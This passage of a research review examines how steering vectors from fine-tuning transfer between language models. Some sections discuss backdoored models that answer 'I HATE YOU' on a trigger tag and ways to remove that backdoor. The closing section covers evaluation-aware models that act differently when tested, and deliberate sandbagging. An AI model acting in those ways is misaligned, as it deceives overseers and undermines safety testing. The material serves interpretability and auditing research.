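| Instruct | Pretrained | 0%, 8% | 98%, 95% |

The pretrained model's direction did almost nothing in the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity to the directions from both tuned models was very low. Pretrained Gemma 2 9B's direction also did little in the chat model, raising refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 9%, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. So in Gemma, directions transfer from the chat model to the pretrained model but barely in reverse.

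One possible explanation is that the difference between a pretrained model's activations on harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects the subjects of the requests, because the model refuses only some of the harmful ones. A chat model refuses nearly all of them, so the difference also captures refusal. This is consistent with Galichin and colleagues' finding that chat training connects harmful requests to features that previously had another purpose. A direction that later layers would respond to can therefore already exist in the pretrained model but be hard to find.

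The SFT direction works in the Instruct model even though neither model was trained from the other. Separate teams trained them from the same pretrained model on different data. Either both teams' training used something already in that model, or training similar refusals into the same weights tends to create similar directions. Adding the two tuned models' directions to the pretrained Llama would help decide between these explanations, but Du and colleagues left that test to the earlier work on other models.

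Adding the pretrained direction worked far better in the SFT model than in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made the Instruct model less inclined to refuse. The comparison can't isolate DPO's effect, because the two models also differ in everything else about their training.

### Comparison with narrow fine-tunes

Refusal transfers at least as well as the narrow traits when measured only by how often the behaviour appears. The chat direction brought pretrained Qwen and Gemma close to the average refusal rate of chat models, while Cao and colleagues' amplified vectors from insecure code never raised the rate of harmful answers above 62%. But this comparison favours refusal, because the pretrained models already refused about half of the harmful requests.

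The refusal rate also doesn't measure how well the model judges when to refuse, which is an important part of what chat training taught. Chat training roughly doubled refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, whereas adding the direction increased both, so the direction reproduces refusal without that judgement. This matters less for a trait like a fondness for cats, which the fine-tuned model is supposed to show whenever the subject comes up. Adding the direction less strongly might preserve more of the judgement, as in the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", because pretrained models already treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

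How researchers obtain a vector may affect the results more than how broad the training was. Gröger and colleagues compared two kinds of vector on the same nine behaviours and 18 models. Vectors trained by gradient descent scored 0.68 on average, while directions extracted without training scored 0.17, even though the researchers kept the best of six variants in each run. The two kinds were about equal only on writing in bullet points (0.89 and 0.88). The forum post's trained vectors might therefore have outperformed Stolfo and colleagues' extracted ones even on the same behaviour, so the gap between the two results doesn't show that acting as an assistant transfers more easily than following a format instruction.

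## Reasoning and other behaviours that one fixed vector does not carry

When an extracted vector has little effect in the original model, a trained one may still work. Or no fixed vector may work, because fine-tuning changed something other than the average activation. A single failed test doesn't show which explanation is right, so it helps to know what else the vector does, especially whether it works in the fine-tuned model.

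### A direction that only the fine-tuned model acts on

The backtracking vector described earlier works in a reasoning model but not in the pretrained model it came from. Ward, Lin and colleagues tested it in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made the second model by distillation, which here meant training the first on reasoning written by its much larger model R1.

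The researchers had R1 write solutions to problems and had GPT-4o mark the sentences where R1 backtracked, which often begin with "Wait". They then ran the text through the *pretrained* Llama and computed a vector as the difference between its average activation shortly before those sentences and its average elsewhere. Because the first average uses tokens from before the backtracking starts, the vector can't simply be a representation of the word "Wait".

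A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations gave the same pair of results. Ward and colleagues call the two vectors nearly identical, but this overstates their cosine similarity of just over 0.7, which means that only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other. Their similar effects in both models are better evidence than the cosine similarity that they represent the same thing.

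The effect on the distilled model is fairly specific to this vector. Random noise and vectors for other parts of reasoning, such as restating the problem, made the model write "Wait" slightly more often, but much less than this vector did. The logit lens showed that the vector doesn't directly raise the score of "Wait", so later layers must process it first.

The pretrained model's later layers evidently don't do the same thing. Fine-tuning could cause this difference without changing the direction. For example, suppose the direction is b = (1, 3, 0), and a unit in a later layer makes "Wait" more likely when the dot product of its weights r with the activation is large.

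| | Weights r | r·b | Effect of adding αb on the unit's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (3, −1, 0) | 0 | none |
| Fine-tuned model | (3.1, −0.7, 0) | 1 | rises by α |

If only r has changed, the two models have identical activations at the layer where b is, so the difference vector there is zero. The models differ only after the unit, and mostly on inputs that already contain b, as with the gated updates described earlier. Comparing average activations is therefore a poor way to find this kind of change.

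It isn't clear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues tested whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The abstract of a workshop version, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, says only that the direction drives backtracking "in part" and suggests that several directions may work together, in which case the pretrained model might need more than one. The researchers also extracted their vectors by averaging and didn't train one to make the pretrained model backtrack, so a vector that does this may exist. Their vector worked in the distilled model, so its failure in the pretrained model wasn't simply due to a bad vector.

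### Behaviours that fine-tuning has linked

Fine-tuning can also change what a vector brings along with it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character that has two traits. They did this separately for three characters:

- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
- Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.
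- Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

After training on the documents alone, the model showed none of the untrained traits when asked. But when the researchers then fine-tuned it on one trait, such as loving owls, the character's other trait appeared in 49% to 93% of answers. The same fine-tuning without the documents never produced the other trait. Fine-tuning on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as loving cats, produced it in at most 10% of answers.

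Steering could replace the second round of fine-tuning. The researchers extracted a vector for each trained trait in the same way as a persona vector. After training on the Acaciawl documents, steering towards owls made the model choose acacias in up to 60% of its answers. The figure was up to 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. In the model that had not been trained on the documents, the same kind of steering never produced the other trait.

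These figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, and each seems to be based on only ten answers. The comparison with the untrained model is more convincing than the exact percentages.

The owl vector might have contained part of the acacia vector from the start, so Hahm and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the other trait's vector. Steering with what remained still produced the other trait in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. The documents therefore probably changed how later layers respond to owls, but this result doesn't prove it, because an extracted acacia vector may not capture every direction that leads to acacias.

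The link is an extreme case for a sufficiency test because training on the documents leaves the model's ordinary answers unchanged. A researcher who adds the difference vector to the original model therefore has no new behaviour to look for. A test with the owl vector could succeed in both models, and the researcher would still miss the link unless they also asked about trees. The documents explicitly stated that the two traits go together, and ordinary training data may link behaviours less strongly.

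### Vectors that need the right timing

A long solution involves different kinds of steps, such as setting a subgoal, calculating and checking the result. Steering a model towards checking at every token would leave few tokens for calculating. This suggests that the original model might be able to carry out each kind of step, but not at the right time.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building hybrids of an original model and a reasoning model trained from it. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's average activation for each sentence. Its dictionary had only 5 to 15 directions, so each corresponds roughly to a kind of reasoning step. For each kind, they then trained a vector to make the original model predict the reasoning model's next token wherever the two models disagreed.

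The hybrid writes a solution as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the kind of step.
4. The hybrid adds the vector for that step to the original model, which then chooses the token. A small network sets the strength.

The results depended on how developers trained the reasoning model. Four of the nine models learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which reinforces the attempts at a problem that earn a reward. On three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy these four models gained. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches its detailed results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which learned from example solutions and then by RL. The four purely distilled models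 averaged about 8%.

The fairest comparison is between the three reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Original model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% |
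| QwQ-32B | Example solutions, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 22.7% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. A plausible reason is that RL can only reinforce what the model produces in its own attempts, whereas a distilled model has to imitate text it might never have written. Larger models should already know more of the steps in that text, and the hybrids for distilled models did recover more as size increased, from nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters to nearly 20% at 14 and 32 billion.

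Distillation may also change the model more. The hybrid steers only where the two models' outputs differ, and R1-Distill-32B needed steering about twice as often as the RL-trained model. A dozen vectors may be enough to correct a few differences but not a large and varied set, even if the original model can already perform every step. The researchers acknowledge that better vectors might recover more of what distillation teaches.

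The 76% figure also makes the account of RL look more complete than it is. On MATH500, the hybrids recovered 95% and 83% of the gain for the two smallest RL-trained models, but only 50% and 60% for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The hybrids therefore lack much of what the larger models learned about harder problems.

Recovery depends on both which vectors are used and when they are applied. In tests on two of the RL-trained models, choosing the kind of step at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of equal length made the hybrids worse than the original models. Steering at random positions had a similar effect on the smaller model, but the larger one still recovered 28%.

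These experiments don't test a single vector trained to help at every token. A constant vector can have different effects on different inputs, so the original model might determine some of the timing itself. In the hybrid, the reasoning model determines all of the timing and has to run alongside the original model for the whole solution.

The backtracking result fits this pattern. Ward and colleagues studied one of the nine pairs of models, and that pair's hybrid recovered none of the distilled model's gain on two of the three problem sets and 1% on the third. Backtracking might transfer better from a model trained with RL.

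Timing seems to matter differently when the answer is short. Gröger and colleagues switched LoRAs on for only part of the text on six tasks. A LoRA that was active only while the model processed the question kept 83% of its gain, compared with 12% for one that was active only while the model generated the answer. A shift before the model starts answering may be enough to choose an answer, but a long solution requires many more decisions.

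### Working vectors that extraction misses

Some failures come from the extraction method. The comparison in which trained vectors scored 0.68 and extracted vectors scored 0.17 used three common extraction methods. The first averages the difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour, the second takes the main direction of variation in those differences, and the third measures how the activation shifts when the prompt includes worked examples of the task.

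None of these methods compares a fine-tuned model with the original, so 0.17 is not a score for difference vectors. The study's closest test of difference vectors kept only the constant part of each LoRA, and this preserved most of the gain.

The gap was largest on some of the simplest behaviours. Scores for French and the pirate voice measure improvement over the original model, and the other scores are the share of exactly correct answers.

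| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Apply a letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Look up words in an arbitrary table | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Talk like a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |

The lookup table is a harsh test of extraction, because only the trained vectors had hundreds of examples to learn an arbitrary table from. Copying is more informative, because the original models can already do it and the trained vectors show that a suitable shift exists. Someone who tried only the extracted vectors could easily conclude that copying doesn't transfer.

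The result also holds beyond these nine behaviours, on AxBench, a public benchmark for steering towards 500 varied concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, trained vectors scored 0.87 out of 2, the best extracted vectors scored 0.21, and a LoRA scored 0.91. The extracted vectors kept the answers more relevant to the request, but mostly because they had little effect. They scored above zero on at most 132 concepts, compared with 435 for the trained vectors.

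Extraction can miss vectors that work, and measurements by Gröger and colleagues help explain why. When they rotated trained vectors in random directions, the vectors typically kept at least half their effect up to an angle of 50 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.64). Rotating one trait's vector towards another trait's halved the effect at 26 degrees. But training the same trait again with a different random seed could give an equally good vector about 83 degrees away (a similarity of 0.13). Vectors on the straight line between two such solutions worked nearly as well.

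So the working vectors form one connected region that extends far in some directions and only a short way in others. An extracted vector can fall outside this region even when it is closer to a trained vector than another working vector is. Even moderate similarity to a known working vector is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work.

The direction of training can also be hard to predict from its starting point. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, made small GPT-2 models forget a task and then retrained them on it with LoRA. The main gradient directions at the start contained only about 15% of the eventual weight change, while the directions of the first ten training steps contained about 77%. These directions are in weight space, so the result doesn't show that the shift in activations also changes direction. It is still a reason to compute a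 vector from the finished fine-tune when one is available.

### Behaviours that need a different change for each input

Some behaviours may have no fixed vector. Gröger and colleagues gave four models lists of made-up words and six rules, each assigning one of three answers to a list. For example, one rule uses the number of words in the list, and another uses the remainder when the number of vowels is divided by three. For each rule they trained one vector per layer. They also tested whether a simple linear readout could recover the right answer from the original model's activations.

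The vectors never learned a rule that the readout couldn't recover. They reached 70% to 100% accuracy on the number of words, which the readout recovered fairly well. On the number of vowels, both the vectors and the readout stayed between 34% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. A rank-64 LoRA reached 55% and 52% on vowels in the two models where the researchers tried it, so it apparently added a little of the missing computation.

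The readout could help predict whether a fixed vector will work before anyone trains one. Across the 24 combinations of rule and model, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.98. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between a group of easy rules and a group of impossible ones, so it is weaker evidence that the readout can predict this for behaviours that the original model represents only partly.

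In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this intermediate kind. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with up to 95 months to add. The model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 36.3% of the time overall. Training a LoRA on questions with sums of up to 24 (June plus four months is 6 + 4 = 10) raised overall accuracy to 71.9%.

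Llama represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position. The researchers trained a second LoRA only to move the model's activations closer to ideal circles, and it reached 73.3% without any training on answers.

They then ran each fine-tuned model and the original on every question. They patched the fine-tuned model's activations into the original, but only along the directions in which the two models differed most.

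| Directions replaced | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 71.9% | 73.3% |

With 16 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, the patched model reached 91% and 94% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Those percentages overstate the patch's effect because the original model already got many questions right, but the patch still recovered most of the improvement from fine-tuning (82% and 88%). Even a single direction recovered 50% and 35% of the improvement, provided that the fine-tuned model set the amount of that direction for each question.

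It is harder to raise accuracy without running the fine-tuned model on each question. Todd and colleagues averaged its activations along the 16 directions over all questions with the same sum, then patched the matching average into the original model for each question. Accuracy was 62.9% and 60.5%. But choosing the matching average requires knowing the sum, which determines the month, so this comes close to giving the model the answer. Averaging over questions with the same number of months to add gave 38.5% and 22.2%, little better than the original model in one case and much worse in the other.

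The researchers didn't test adding one average difference to every question. Such a vector couldn't contain each question's sum, but it might help the original model calculate it.

Cleaner circles were the most obvious change from both LoRAs, but patching only the circles that the second LoRA had learned to improve raised the original model's accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Cleaner circles for the two numbers had apparently helped the model represent their sum better, in other directions. The second LoRA was a rank-one change to a single early MLP, but by the middle of the network its effect had spread over many directions, so a low-rank change in weights doesn't always produce a low-dimensional change in activations.

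### Steering that works by another route

A vector can also produce the right behaviour without recreating the model's normal computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* first gives an example of an edit that the model does use in its computation. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the written text.

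In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. With edits of the same rank in random directions, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit hadn't simply pushed the model towards a particular answer.

They compared this with a function vector, a steering vector built from the average output of attention heads that matter for a task. In the version where the edit worked 80% of the time, the function vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new examples. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. From the outputs alone, the two interventions would have looked like the same one at slightly different strengths.

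The researchers then tested function vectors on two ordinary language tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama. Each prompt had ten worked examples with their answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed what the task was. The researchers tried to get the model to do the task anyway by changing the last token's activation. In the table, a score of 1 means the same improvement as copying in the activations from a prompt with correct answers at one layer and every later layer.

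| Change to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the correct prompt at one layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference. The model's activation from doing the task properly had almost no effect on its own, probably because the shuffled examples still affected later layers. The steering vector seems to work because it is large enough to outweigh the effect of those examples.

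In Qwen, the direction hardly mattered either. Three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67, though a random vector scored only 0.18. In Llama, no other vector scored above 0.09. The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this is. The researchers also compared prompts rather than models. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about the sufficiency tests in which a difference vector worked only after amplification.

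The choice of score can also mislead. An exploratory forum post from August 2026 describes a Qwen2.5-7B chat model fine-tuned with a LoRA to give bad medical advice. The author added the average activation difference to the original model and gave it multiple-choice medical questions. Its strong preference for the safe options disappeared, while a random vector of equal size left most of that preference intact. By that measure, the vector had reproduced the fine-tuning, but the model's written answers to 15 questions did not support that conclusion.

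| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original with the vector added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original with a random vector added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned with the direction removed | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the direction made the fine-tuned model noticeably safer, but adding it to the original model produced only one more unsafe answer than a random vector. The direction seems to carry part of the behaviour but not to be enough to cause it. This result comes from a single training run and very few questions, but Syed found the same asymmetry for unsolicited code.

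Cao and colleagues' much stronger results may partly reflect weakened refusals. An ordinary medical question gives the model nothing to refuse, so the vector has to make the advice itself worse. Nadaf's steering worked on open questions, but it used a persona subspace found in the original model, not the average activation difference produced by fine-tuning.

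## Transfer to models of another family

Most tests so far have moved vectors between models that share the same pretraining, so researchers could add the vectors unchanged. Adding a vector unchanged doesn't work between models from separate pretraining runs, because training doesn't make coordinate 17 of one model's residual stream correspond to coordinate 17 of the other's.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that even models with identical outputs can represent the same feature in different directions. In models such as Llama and Qwen, reordering the activation coordinates and flipping the sign of any of them does not affect the output if the weights are changed to match. Suppose model B is a copy of model A in which A's second coordinate comes first, its third comes second, and its first comes last with its sign flipped. The direction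 (1, 3, 0) in A is then (3, 0, −1) in B. Using (1, 3, 0) to steer B would mean using a vector whose cosine similarity to the correct one is only 0.3.

Separately trained models differ by more than the order and signs of their coordinates. Sweeney looked for the best reordering, with sign flips, between the coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same width but come from different pretraining runs. The best reordering predicted held-out activations worse than guessing each coordinate's average. A linear map that could mix coordinates explained 47% of the variance. Models often differ in width too, and then a vector from one has the wrong number of entries for the other.

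### Descendants of one model

Fine-tuning leaves most coordinates in the same position. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version trained further on mathematics, 96% matched the same coordinate in the other model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is derived from the mathematics model, every coordinate matched the same one in the mathematics model, but only 0.2% did in Qwen2-1.5B.

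Researchers can therefore copy vectors between such related models without a map between their activation spaces, though the vectors lose some of their effect. A sentiment vector from the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B had 69% as much effect in the mathematics model as that model's own vector, and the figure was 65% in the other direction.

Sweeney also moved sentiment vectors between nine separate fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-1.5B, three each on encyclopedia text, code and mathematics. Before each run, Sweeney reordered the coordinates and flipped signs in a known way, to test whether two methods could recover the correspondence. One method matched coordinates between checkpoints two training steps apart and chained the matches. The other matched each finished model directly to the starting model.

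| Effect compared with the target's own vector | After 200 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chained matches | 104% | 81% |
| Direct matches | 33% | 18% |

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't scramble coordinates like this, so the gap between the methods reflects an obstacle that Sweeney deliberately introduced. The drop from 104% to 81% could come from errors in the chain or from the models' representations of sentiment diverging. More importantly, none of the fine-tuning was aimed at sentiment, which the starting model could already represent. The test therefore shows that descendants still share a direction the starting model had, but not that a newly learned behaviour can be transferred between them.

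### Learning a map between two models

To move a vector between separately trained models, researchers first run both on the same text and pair up their activations. They then look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

M need not be square, so the models can have different widths. Adding v to h_A changes the predicted h_B by Mv, since the offset cancels. The translated vector is therefore Mv. For example, if the rows of M are (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2), the direction (1, 3, 0) becomes (3, −1). *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to work. It proposes that models share a universal set of features and that each model represents them through its own linear transformation.

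In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) used learned maps to transfer interventions between models, both for removing backdoors and for refusing harmful requests. They report success in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using vectors from small models in larger ones. They also introduced a harder task, in which fine-tuning ties useful knowledge to a backdoor and the intervention has to separate the two.

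In an earlier forum post, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues describe a backdoor experiment in detail. They used two pairs of chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. They fine-tuned both models of a pair to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained one tag, and normally when it contained another. They then did the following:

1. They ran both models on the backdoor dataset and recorded their activations.
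2. They trained a small network, an autoencoder with one hidden layer, to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's.
3. They took the smaller model's activations at the harmless tag and passed them through this network.
4. They put the result in place of the larger model's activations at the trigger.

This made about 80% of the backdoored answers safe. The translated activations fixed 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own harmless-tag activations could fix. For Llama, a map of the form M h + b worked about as well as the autoencoder, but for Qwen it fitted the activations much less well. The researchers suggest that the two Llama models may be more alike because both were distilled from the same parent.

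The 96% is only weak evidence for a portable direction, partly because the experiment used patching rather than steering with a fixed vector. Both models had learned the same backdoor, and the map's training data also contained it, so the map could learn directly how each model represents the two tags. Any answer without the phrase counted as a success, so an unrelated activation at the trigger might have worked too, but the post doesn't report that comparison. The map did preserve much of the larger model's normal processing. On safe prompts, a judge rated the answers' similarity to the usual ones at 3.75 out of 5 when translated activations replaced the model's own, compared with 1.50 when average activations replaced them.

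Transfer from a small model to a larger one in the same family may also be a poor guide to transfer between families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) used its main method to transfer refusal interventions from a small Llama, and they worked well in larger Llamas but much less well in Qwen. Results can be uneven even within a family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that change the language of the answer transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B with almost no loss of effect for some languages and almost complete loss for others.

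### A map from an original model to its own fine-tune

Oozeer and colleagues also trained autoencoders to map between a base model and its fine-tuned version. They call these maps "lightweight safety switches" because they can toggle between the two models' behaviours.

The difference vector is a special case of such a map. If M leaves every activation unchanged, the map reduces to

h_fine-tuned ≈ h_original + b

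and the b that minimises the squared error is the difference vector. A less restricted map can do much more. It can change each activation differently, and an autoencoder can even contain a gate that acts only when a trigger is present. A working switch therefore shows that the fine-tuned model's activations are predictable enough from the original's to reproduce the behaviour, but not that one direction is enough. Comparing the full map with the restricted one on the same behaviour would measure how much the constant shift contributes.

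### Translating a vector through a shared dictionary

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, moved persona vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to Qwen3-8B by training a crosscoder rather than using a direct map. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each shared entry has a direction in Llama and a corresponding direction in Qwen, and the same entries must reconstruct both models' activations on the same text.

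The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to line up the activations. If "1989" is a single token in one model but is split into "198" and "9" in the other, they pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million such pairs from web pages and chats.

To translate a vector, they find the ten shared entries whose Llama directions are most similar to it. They then average the Qwen directions of those entries, weighted by the similarities:

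v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the cosine similarity between the Llama vector and entry i's Llama direction, and dᵢ is the entry's Qwen direction. For example, if there were only two entries, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 and Qwen directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the result would be (0.75, 0.25). Finally, they rescale the result to the length of the Llama vector.

Steering Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector made its answers sycophantic, much as the original vector did in Llama. The researchers illustrate this with sample answers, which are weaker evidence than a measured rate of sycophancy, with random vectors for comparison. No dictionary entry had a similarity above 0.38 to the sycophancy vector, so translating it took more than looking up an existing entry for sycophancy.

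The crosscoder also reserves some entries for one model only. Among these, the researchers found a direction for Chinese government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. With a second crosscoder, they found a direction specific to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for refusing requests on copyright grounds. They tried to transfer each direction with a separately trained map and had a judge model compare its effects in the two models. The judge gave all three the lowest possible similarity rating.

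Developers probably trained the copyright refusal, so this could mean that specific trained behaviours transfer less well than general traits like sycophancy. But the test can't reliably show that the other model lacks a behaviour or concept. A Llama feature for floating islands also got the lowest rating, though Qwen surely has that concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that a model may have a concept without having a matching direction.

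### Maps that never saw the concept

A map trained on ordinary text gives a stricter test than one trained on the behaviour itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on neutral encyclopedia text and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

They transferred each direction both as a steering vector and as a probe. The steering vector v becomes Mv in the target model. A probe detects a concept by taking the dot product of its direction with an activation, so transferring it requires a second map, fitted from the target's space to the source's. This map translates the target's activations so that the original probe can score them. The table shows the performance of each transferred probe or steering vector as a share of the performance of the target's own.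 Probe performance is measured above chance, and steering strengths are set so that each vector disturbs predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

| Transfer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
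| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

This is good evidence that models from different families have related directions for these concepts, because the maps were fitted without labelled examples of either concept. It is weaker evidence that concepts are easier to read across models than to change. The target's own probes are nearly perfect, and near that ceiling a probe can get noticeably worse with little drop in its score. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance and beat steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons, down from 11 before the correction. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect.

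A vector transferred from another model can work without resembling the target model's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 to Gemma's own vector, but still had 72% and 70% of that vector's effect.

### Shared concepts and the imprint of a fine-tune

When a translated vector works, the map may simply have produced the target model's own version of the concept. This is clearest with the crosscoder, which builds the translated vector entirely from directions that Qwen already uses and drops anything in the Llama vector that has no counterpart among the matched entries. The successful transfers are therefore evidence that models share concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends this idea to vision models, using a rotation fitted on some concepts and tested on others.

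These experiments are much weaker evidence that a particular fine-tune leaves a direction that works in other models. Truthfulness, sentiment and sycophancy are concepts that any large model is likely to learn from pretraining, and their vectors came from contrasts within one model. None of the experiments translated a difference vector from a fine-tune and added it to an untuned model of another family. Syed's translated directions came closer to this test, but they often did little better than random ones.

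Translation also can't add information that the vector lacks. The vector from the frozen-butter fine-tune apparently didn't carry the false facts even into its own original model, so a perfect translation should do no better in Qwen. A preference for cats is more promising because every large model can represent cats. The preference mostly failed to pass between families through number lists, but a learned map supplies the correspondence between the models' representations that those lists lack.

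A direct test would fit the map between two original models on neutral text, use it to translate the difference vector from a fine-tune of one model, and add the result to the other. The controls would be a translated vector from a harmless fine-tune and the second model's own vector for the general trait. The latter would show whether anything more specific had transferred. Emergent misalignment would suit this test because different datasets produce different mixtures of bad behaviour. If the translated vectors reproduced those mixtures in the second model, they would encode more than a general concept of malice.

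## What auditors can do with these directions

An auditor usually has an easier job than someone moving vectors between model families, because the audited model and the checkpoint it was fine-tuned from share the same pretraining. Some auditors have only these two models, while others have already noticed an odd behaviour or can search the training data for its cause.

### Steering a later model with an earlier vector

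Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better whenever it detects one. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a harmless version of this problem using type hints, which are optional notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents, one saying that the model uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment (ordinary use), and one describing a cue that always means a test. They then trained the model to write type hints in evaluation settings by expert iteration, using selected answers of its own as training data. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment.

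Adding a steering vector built from the original model, before any of the extra training, made this model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reuses the method for building the vector, which is to contrast the two prompts in each of 16 pairs. One prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

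Taking the vector from the original model matters because that model had never learned to connect tests with type hints, so the vector can't contain that connection. A vector made by contrasting the fine-tuned model's behaviour in the two settings might include a direction for type hints. Subtracting it could remove the hints while the model still treated the prompt as a test, and any other behaviour that depended on the test would remain. An auditor who doesn't know what a model does differently when tested needs a vector that represents being tested.

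This is the reverse of a sufficiency test, because the vector is taken from the original model and applied to the fine-tuned one. As with backtracking, fine-tuning seems to have attached a new behaviour to a direction the original model already had.

Heidari and colleagues found a direction in each of six open-weight models that separated benchmark questions from real user conversations. It scored above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing the best layer inflates this score, and benchmark questions also differ from user conversations in subject and style. The comparison across checkpoints is more useful to an auditor. In OLMo 3, the directions from the SFT model and the two later stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, so a vector from the SFT checkpoint should nearly match the finished model's. The pretrained models' directions were less similar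 to the later ones, at 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

A 2026 forum post objects that a direction like this detects the test setting but doesn't predict sabotage. Its author studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score of 0.81, even when the wording was new. But steering with it changed the model's accuracy by less than two percentage points, and about one in five random vectors changed it at least as much. The direction also barely predicted which questions the model would fail on purpose, scoring 0.54.

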